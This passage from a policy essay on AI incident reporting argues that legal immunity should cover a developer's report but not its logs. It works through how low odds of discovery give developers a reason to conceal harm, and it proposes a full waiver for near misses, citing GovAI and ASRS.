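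The reply is right in principle, but it depends on other evidence being available. A plane crash leaves wreckage, radar tracks and flight recorders. After an AI incident, the developer's logs may be the only record. If they are, a rule that kept them out of court along with the report would in practice free the developer from liability. The immunity should therefore cover only the report, and the law should make developers preserve the logs, as GovAI proposes, and hand them over when a victim sues.

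Even this narrow immunity leaves a developer with a reason to hide harm that nobody has traced to it. Suppose its model has done $10 million of damage to people who have a 10% chance of discovering the cause. The developer would pay $1 million on average if it stayed silent and $10 million if it told them. To give it a financial reason to tell them without reducing what it owes, the total it would pay if caught would have to exceed $100 million. A court could award that much against a large developer, but the state fines are much too small.

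Near misses are easier to handle because nobody has a loss to recover, so a full waiver would take nothing from any victim. ASRS already has a similar limit, since its protections do not extend to accidents. Where an AI system has done harm, a legislature could protect the developer's report on the condition that the developer also told the people who were harmed.
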